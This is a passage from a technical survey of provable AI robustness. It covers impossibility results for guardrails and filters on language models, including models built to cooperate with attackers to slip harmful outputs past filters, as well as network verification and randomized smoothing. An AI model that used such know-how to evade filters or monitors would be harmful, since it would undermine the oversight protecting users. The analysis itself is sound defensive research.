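- Time-lock puzzles exist. People can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a long computation.
- The model is one that the researchers construct specially for the proof.

The conclusion is that some source of prompts leads the model to produce harmful outputs, and no such filter can tell those prompts from innocent ones.

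The second assumption rules out the guardrail that blocks everything, which is a clear advantage over Vassilev's proof. The first is more open to debate. Ball and colleagues argue that if a company could afford a filter as powerful as the model, it could train a new model to replace the one it distrusts. But a company might still prefer to run two different models and have one check the other. That would be expensive, but this theorem doesn't show that it would fail.

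Two further theorems in the same work cover any filter that runs in polynomial time. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, they share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key. Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters on outputs, which holds even for some filters that run longer than the model. For this theorem they construct both the model and the standard of harm, which the filter cannot access directly. The theorem does not apply where a program can easily recognise a harmful answer.

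Ball and colleagues prove that external filters can't make some models safe, and conclude that the same is true of models in general. They accept that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a type of flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to look for similar weaknesses in ordinary models, but it isn't evidence that those models have them.

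The theorem also assumes that some time-lock puzzles can't be solved quickly. In the best-known one, the solver has to square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help much, but someone who factored the product would have a shortcut. If mathematicians found a fast way to solve every time-lock puzzle, the main theorem would no longer apply. The version with a shared secret key relies on one-way functions, so it would fail if P = NP. Anyone who uses these results to argue that every defence must fail is therefore relying on a mathematical construction that resists attack.

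### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, April 2026) presents an impossibility theorem that needs no cryptography. The theorem covers defences that use a function D to rewrite each prompt x as D(x) before it reaches the model. A score f(x) measures how unacceptable the model's response to x would be, and prompts that score below a threshold τ count as safe.

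A developer might want D to have three properties. It should be continuous, so that very similar prompts lead to very similar rewritten prompts. It should preserve utility, which here means leaving every safe prompt unchanged. And it should be complete, which means that every rewritten prompt scores below τ. The theorem shows that D can't have all three if the score is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), and some prompts score below τ and others above it.

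The proof uses a continuous path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The score starts below τ and ends above it, so there is a first point z where it equals τ. Every earlier point on the path is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. These points come arbitrarily close to z, and D is continuous, so D must leave z unchanged too. D(z) therefore has a score of τ, not below it, so D is not complete. A similar argument about sets of points covers connected spaces that lack such paths. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean.

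The prompt z only reaches the threshold. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. A defence could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and rewrite every larger number as 0.5. This defence is continuous, preserves utility and never lets a score go above 0.5. It fails the definition of completeness only because some scores equal 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

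This solution doesn't work for every arrangement of prompts. If the unsafe prompts formed a disc surrounded by safe ones, a continuous defence could not move the whole disc onto its rim, because that would require tearing the disc. At least one prompt would stay above the threshold.

Bhatt and colleagues also proved that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if the score rises steeply enough near z. The condition is

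G > ℓ(K + 1)

G is how fast the score rises as prompts move from z into the unsafe region. K limits how much the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the greatest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewritten version. If the condition holds, the defence can't bring the score down fast enough.

They tested this on a map of responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Of the map's 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. The simulated defences moved each cell to another position. For one smooth defence, G was 23.6 and ℓ(K + 1) was 1.77. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe. But the researchers had designed this defence to move cells almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score, so it had little chance of working. A defence that could jump up to eight grid steps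 towards safety left no unsafe cells, but it was not continuous, so the theorem didn't apply to it.

The results apply only to a continuous defence that rewrites prompts and preserves utility. Bhatt and colleagues list what they do not rule out:

- training the model itself to behave safely
- changes to the model's architecture
- discontinuous defences, such as strict blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer
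- filters on outputs, combinations of defences, and human review
- systems that adapt their thresholds
- systems with several components, in which a classifier may reject or redirect a prompt

This list does not cover refusing a request, which is the most familiar thing a guardrail does. The introduction to the same paper gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences it studies, which makes the theorem look broader than it is. According to the web page for *The Defense Trilemma*, giving up continuity results in a filter that rejects prompts at the boundary, equivalent to a blocklist, which many developers would be happy with if it worked.

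### What continuity means for text

Text doesn't form a connected space in the ordinary sense. A prompt can change by one letter but not by a thousandth of a letter, so there is no continuous path from one prompt to another. If every prompt is an isolated point, every defence is automatically continuous, and the theorem's assumption of connectedness fails.

Bhatt and colleagues give the smallest possible example, which has only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. The defence leaves the safe prompt unchanged and replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one. It is continuous, preserves utility and is complete.

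They answer this by placing real prompts in a larger, connected space and filling in the scores between them. A standard theorem guarantees that a continuous function can match any finite set of measured scores. The impossibility result then applies to the larger space, but the point z may lie between real prompts and correspond to no text, in which case an attacker who can only type cannot send it.

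Language models turn tokens into lists of numbers, which lie in a continuous space. But there are only finitely many tokens, so text of a given length can reach only finitely many points in that space. An attacker who could feed other points directly into the model would already have bypassed the defence, because the defence works on prompts.

It's also unclear why a developer would want a continuous defence, since a single added word can make an acceptable request unacceptable.

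Bhatt and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't involve continuity, for finite sets of prompts. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. If it rewrites an unsafe prompt u as a safe prompt s, then u and s both come out as s, because the defence leaves s unchanged.

Such a defence is meant to replace forbidden requests with harmless ones, so this is hardly a limitation. Bhatt and colleagues call the loss of information the mechanism by which the defence works. But the model receives the same prompt whether the user sent u or s, so a company that wants to detect attempted attacks has to examine prompts before the defence rewrites them.

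## Proving robustness by bounding a network's output

The equations an attacker uses to work out how to change an input can also be used to prove that no change within a budget will work. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as "every picture within 0.031 of this one gets the label 'cat'". A sound verifier never declares a false property true. A complete one also settles every case by finding either a proof or an input that violates the property. When a sound verifier finds a proof, the claim that an exploit exists is false for that region and property.

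### An exact check of a collision-avoidance system

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for the certified computers on board. They then trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

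Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But speeds and distances vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover every encounter.

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If the case that applies to each ReLU were known, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could then quickly determine whether any input violates the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

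The Reluplex program avoids trying most combinations of ReLU states. It first looks for numbers that satisfy the linear equations, even if some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, and then repairs the mismatches one at a time. If the same ReLU has needed repair five times, the program splits the problem into two cases, one for each state. It also keeps narrowing the range of every number in the network, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one state. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

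Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two require that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and the program proved both for all 42 networks it checked. For another property, it found an input for which a network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. One proof took 50 hours, and five other checks ran out of time.

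The program can also measure robustness. For one input, it found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 and proved, apart from a small risk of rounding errors, that none exists within 0.025.

### Why exact verification can be slow

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition on a, b and c:

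1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can do this for all n conditions and add up the results. The total can reach n only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. (The full proof adds ReLUs that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

This result is about the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were much easier to verify. It also applies to attackers, because an attack that always finds a violating input when one exists would solve the same NP-complete problem. In practice the attacker's job is easier, because one violation is enough, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. If P = NP, most ciphers would be undermined, but both jobs could be done in polynomial time, which would make robustness easier to prove, at least in theory.

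### Bounding the output with intervals

A verifier can be much faster if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. The simplest such method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound on every value in the network.

Suppose a tiny network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − c

and labels the input "cat" if y is positive. The original input is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.1. So x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

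The difference x₁ − x₂ is then between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.9. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. If c = 0.5, adding the two ranges and subtracting c puts y between 0.1 and 0.9. This simple arithmetic proves that none of the infinitely many allowed changes can alter the label.

If c = 0.7, the same calculation puts y between −0.1 and 0.7, which doesn't prove that the label is safe, although it is. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so x₂ cancels out and y equals 2x₁ − c, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. (For c = 0.5, it ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.) The interval calculation reaches −0.1 by setting x₂ to 0.3 in the first term and 0.1 in the second, but x₂ must have the same value in both terms.

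The method is therefore sound but not complete, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. Each layer of a deep network adds more of this slack, so the final interval is often too wide to be useful.

### Straight lines and separate cases

Linear relaxation reduces the slack by tracking how each number depends on the inputs. CROWN, a widely used version, puts one straight line below each ReLU's curve and another above it, then combines the lines through the whole network. In the example, both ReLUs are straight lines over the allowed range, so CROWN gets y = 2x₁ − 0.7 and proves that y is at least 0.1.

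The lines matter when a ReLU could be in either state. Suppose the attacker may now raise x₂ as far as 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂, which we will call z, then lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), and using it in place of the first ReLU gives

y ≥ (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ − 0.7

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.3α − 0.2. With α = 0, the lower limit is −0.2 and the proof fails. With α = 1, the limit is 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

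α-CROWN uses gradients to find good values of α. An attacker also uses gradients, but a poor search has opposite consequences in the two cases. When an attack search does badly, the network looks more robust than it is. When the search for α does badly, the verifier may miss a proof, but it can't produce a false one, because every permitted α gives a valid limit.

Sometimes no choice of lines is good enough. Suppose the developer also wants to prove that y stays below 0.55. The best line above the first ReLU runs from 0 at z = −0.1 to 0.5 at z = 0.5, and it gives an upper limit of about 0.567. Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into two cases:

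- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at most 0.5.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the first ReLU outputs 0, and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at most 0.4.

Both limits are below 0.55, so the property holds. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. Its β part lets the calculation for each case use that case's defining condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂. The method is complete if it keeps splitting until it has fixed every ReLU's state, but the number of cases can double with each split.

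### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing.

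These are its results on some of the networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved true | Shown false | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

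The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. In 2017, some checks took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions let the attacker change only a single pixel, so the results don't show that VGG16 resists ordinary attacks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the questions for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers and left out images that basic CROWN could handle. Verifiers would probably settle a larger share of questions about randomly chosen images.

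One entrant, SuperSimple, tested how far simple methods go. It ran projected gradient descent to look for violations, then tried linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Ordinary gradient attacks therefore found most of the known violations, and the more elaborate methods mattered mainly for proofs.

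The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a wrong answer. Its developers had created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Verifiers work much better on networks trained to be verified. Adversarial training uses the worst input an attack can find, which may not be the worst that exists. Certified training instead uses limits like those in the interval example. The training program computes the highest loss the limits allow and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This makes the network more robust and its limits tighter.

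Training on interval limits alone tends to make a network less accurate, because the limits are loose and penalise the network for outputs that no allowed input can produce. Newer methods therefore combine the interval loss with the loss from an ordinary attack. Two 2026 papers, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also have the network learn from a second network that has already been adversarially trained.

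### Networks with limited steepness

Another approach builds the proof into the network's design by keeping its Lipschitz constant L small.

Suppose L = 1, so the list of scores never moves further than the input does in the ℓ2 norm. A picture scores 1.0 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", its closest rival. The attacker has to close a gap of 0.6. The most efficient way is to lower one score and raise the other by equal amounts. If the list of scores moves a distance r, each of the two can change by r/√2, which closes the gap by √2 × r. The label is therefore safe from any change smaller than 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. In general, the safe distance is

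(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that this certificate costs only one ordinary run of the network.

A useful value for L is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid but often very high limit. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of more than a million, which would shrink the safe distance in the example to less than a millionth. Developers therefore try to give every layer a constant of 1, usually by using orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a list of numbers but never stretch it. Training also has to widen the gap between the highest scores, because a network with tiny gaps can only be certified for tiny distances, even if its constant is known.

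Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation by updating each matrix with a small rotation, so that it stays very nearly orthogonal. They also replaced convolutions with a step that shifts some of the numbers to neighbouring positions, which doesn't stretch distances either. These changes let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

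On ImageNet, the largest network classified 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for a budget of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that budget, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this type in the comparison. Larger networks generally did better, as the law of robustness would suggest, although the law doesn't prove that size was the reason.

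### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that also come with a proof at the stated budget. These are recent results for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
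| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The figures for certified training come from Ladner and colleagues, and those for LipNeXt from Hu and colleagues, who added AI-generated images to the training data. Certified training's 35.49% is not the record at ℓ∞ 8/255. Networks with limited Lipschitz constants have long led there, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

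The two norms are hard to compare, but an ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, moves each number by 0.0025, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number by 0.031. LipNeXt's 81.7% therefore applies to a much weaker attacker.

At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best adversarially trained network classified 73.71% of attacked photographs correctly, more than twice the certified figure in the table. Weak verification explains very little of this difference. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 1.34% of the images undecided for the network with certified training, so at most 36.83% of the images can be both correctly classified and robust for that network. The adversarially trained network is probably much more robust, but nobody has proved it.

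At the smaller budget of 2/255, verification is more of an obstacle. A wider network classified more unaltered images correctly (85.37%) than the narrower one, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, and 14.33% of images remained undecided. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be between 60.28% and 74.61%, while the narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider network might be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

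Every certified image is a counterexample to the idea that an attacker can always find a small change that fools the network. But each certificate covers only one image, so an attacker can still choose an image that has no certificate.

### What intervals can and cannot certify

Although networks with certified training are less accurate than ordinary ones, interval arithmetic is not limited to simple functions. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives nearly exact limits. For every box of inputs in the region, the calculated limits are within that tolerance of the function's true lowest and highest values.

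The example with c = 0.7 shows how this is possible. On the original box of inputs, the network gives the same outputs as ReLU(2x₁) − 0.7. Interval arithmetic bounds the network's output between −0.1 and 0.7, but it bounds this simpler formula between 0.1 and 0.5, which is the exact range. So whether the proof succeeds can depend on how a network computes a function, even when the outputs are identical.

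If the classes are separated by more than twice an ℓ∞ budget, as Yang and colleagues found for several image collections, the theorem implies that a network exists whose robustness can be certified with intervals. But it doesn't show that training would find this network or that the network would be a practical size.

The same three researchers proved two limits in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman et al., 2021). The first is that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent robustness requirement for those points that interval arithmetic can't prove.

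This is compatible with the earlier theorem because the choices come in a different order. The 2019 theorem starts with a function and a tolerance, for which a suitable network exists, while the 2021 theorem starts with a network, for which some requirement is too demanding. The 2019 order matches the situation of a developer with a fixed budget in mind.

The second limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. For any budget below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that budget. The number of points needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the budget.

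A network with a zigzag output shows why. Suppose it has to label the numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on alternately positive and negative, and its output runs up and down between 1 and −1 with a slope of 1. Each turn needs another ReLU with a slope of 2, and these slopes mostly cancel in the true output. After ten turns, changing the input by 0.1 still changes the true output by only 0.1. But each of the ten active ReLUs contributes a change of 0.2, and interval arithmetic adds these up to 2, which makes the bounds too wide to show whether the output is positive.

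A second hidden layer can avoid this by setting the parts of the network that handle distant numbers to exactly 0, so they add nothing to the interval. The 2021 results are therefore limits on one method of proof and on particular designs. They don't show that robust networks can't exist, or that other methods can't certify them.

### Transformers and language

Researchers have made much less progress in proving robustness for transformers, the design behind current language models. Attention layers in transformers multiply numbers that all depend on the input. The product x × x gets steeper without limit as x grows, and a standard attention layer similarly has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks.

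The vision transformers at VNN-COMP were tiny by current standards. They had two or three layers, classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and were tested with an ℓ∞ budget of just 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 images.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so a false claim of robustness would probably have gone undetected. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

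For language models, even small budgets can make the limits useless. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied BERT-tiny, a very small language model. With a budget of 0.002, standard limits were too loose to distinguish two of the model's attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. Limits designed around actual paraphrases of a sentence could distinguish them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead seeks guarantees about how likely rare unsafe outputs are. Such a guarantee is weaker than a proof that no input produces an unsafe output.

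Verifiers can already check some small text classifiers. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes classifiers that recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and others that recognise medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers put a box around the numbers for a sentence and its variations, including typing errors and paraphrases, and the verifier has to determine whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

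α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions. It proved the property for 418 boxes and found a wrongly labelled point in the other 662. But such a point may not correspond to any sentence. The 418 proofs do cover every sentence whose numbers fall inside those boxes. They don't cover a new paraphrase that the separate language model places outside.

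## Randomized smoothing and guarantees from added noise

Verifiers that bound a network's output have to track the attacker's changes through every layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. A program adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further an attacker has to move the input to change that answer.

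Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is a list of independent random numbers, one for each number in the input, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The intuition, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, is that a small change to a picture can completely change f's answer but hardly moves the cloud of noisy pictures that g relies on.

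Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to x with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

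### Why a large majority gives a guarantee

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, "cat" and "dog". Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat", and an attacker moves the picture by a distance r. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The label stays "cat" if f still labels more than half of the shifted copies "cat".

The theorem assumes nothing else about f, so the proof has to cover the worst classifier that fits the 99%. This classifier outputs "dog" where that helps the attacker most, on pictures that are common in the shifted cloud but rare in the original one. These lie furthest out in the direction of the attack, so the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the attack, with 1% of the original cloud beyond it.

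With σ = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 from the original picture. If the attacker moves the picture 1.0 towards it, the centre of the cloud is 0.16 short of the boundary, and 63% of the copies are on the "cat" side. At 1.16 the vote is tied. In general, after a move of length r, the share of "cat" votes is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), which is above one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This limit on r is the formula for R with pB = 1 − pA.

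Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities fails just beyond R.

The linear panda classifier from earlier shows why the noise has to be large. Its picture is 0.6 from the boundary in the ℓ2 norm. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's answers, and the formula gives exactly this distance. With σ = 0.5, 88% of the noisy copies stay on the "panda" side, so R is 0.6. R is also 0.6 in theory when σ = 0.01, but confirming it would require showing that fewer than one in 10^780 noisy copies cross the boundary.

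### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so a program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often f returned that label. From the count they calculated a lower limit on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The program returns the radius for this limit if the limit is above one half, and otherwise returns no answer.

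If 99 of 100 copies get the label "cat", the lower limit on pA is only 0.911, and R is 0.67 for σ = 0.5. If 99,000 of 100,000 do, the limit is 0.989 and R is 1.145, close to the ideal 1.16. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on pA | R for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
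| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Unlike a sound verifier's proof, a certificate from sampling can be false. With a 0.1% chance of failure, up to ten in 10,000 attempts to certify an image could, on average, produce a false certificate because of unlucky noise samples. Lowering that chance to one in a million only reduces the largest radius in the table from 1.91 to 1.82.

The running time is a bigger problem. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program returned no label for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by making a change slightly smaller than R that leaves the vote almost tied. The theorem guarantees that the most common label stays the same, but the program may keep returning no label.

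*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduced the number of runs for users who only need to know whether an input is robust at one radius. The program can stop as soon as it has enough votes to decide, with the same statistical guarantee.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the input. This cut the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold and made it up to 494 times faster on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that the guarantee remains valid, but it now depends on the linear approximation being good, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need.

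### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Smoothing only works if f can recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy photographs. They reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, at a time when no other certified defence was practical for a dataset of that size.

More noise makes larger radii possible, but it also obscures the input. Suppose the correct label is "A" for numbers between −1 and 1 and "B" for all others, and f always gives the correct label. If the input is 0 and σ is 0.5, about 95% of the noisy copies stay between −1 and 1, so the smoothed classifier correctly answers "A". If σ is 1.5, fewer than half do, so it wrongly answers "B". *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports experiments in which the average certified radius grew until σ was somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, and then shrank.

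Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and then passed the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%, without any further training.

A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used only one step, which was faster and gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. Repeated steps gave sharper pictures with invented details. With very heavy noise, even one step could produce a picture that looked like a different class. At a radius of 3, the method did worse than several earlier methods.

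Later work adapted the classifier to these errors. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained it further on cleaned-up pictures, leaving out those that no longer showed the right object. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the noise that made classification hardest and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

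In most of this work, the figures for different radii come from systems with different noise levels. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 comes from a system with σ = 0.25, which cannot certify anything at a radius of 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a single system that chooses the noise level for each picture. Because an attacker might try to change that choice, a second smoothed model makes it and certifies the radius within which it stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii, and their chances of failure add up.

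These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025, one system | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | not given |

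Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 photographs, so the margin of error on the 74% is about plus or minus nine percentage points. Jang and colleagues tested 1,000 and reached 60.1% at a radius of 1, far above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached with a network of limited steepness. However, that network's certificates have no sampling error and need only one run.

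Some papers also report the average certified radius, which can be misleading. A constant classifier has an unlimited radius on every picture it labels correctly, so its average is unlimited too. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with methods that raised the average were consistently less robust on difficult pictures.

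### The barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

The guarantees are much weaker when the attacker can change every pixel. A 224 by 224 picture with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. Shifting every number by the same amount therefore gives an ℓ2 change 388 times that amount. The radius of 1.16 from the first example guarantees only 1.16/388, or about 0.003 per number, in the ℓ∞ norm, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

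To cover the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, R would have to be about 12.2. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Three papers from 2020 proved, under different assumptions, that other kinds of noise can't do much better. In all three, d is how many numbers the input contains.

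- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require it to protect every possible base classifier. The typical noise on at least 99% of the pixels must then grow in proportion to √d times the budget.
- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise on each number is independent and follows the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest ℓ∞ radius anyone can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.
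- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) assumes that the certificate uses only the probability that f answers correctly under noise. No kind of noise can then give useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above some constant times 1/√d.

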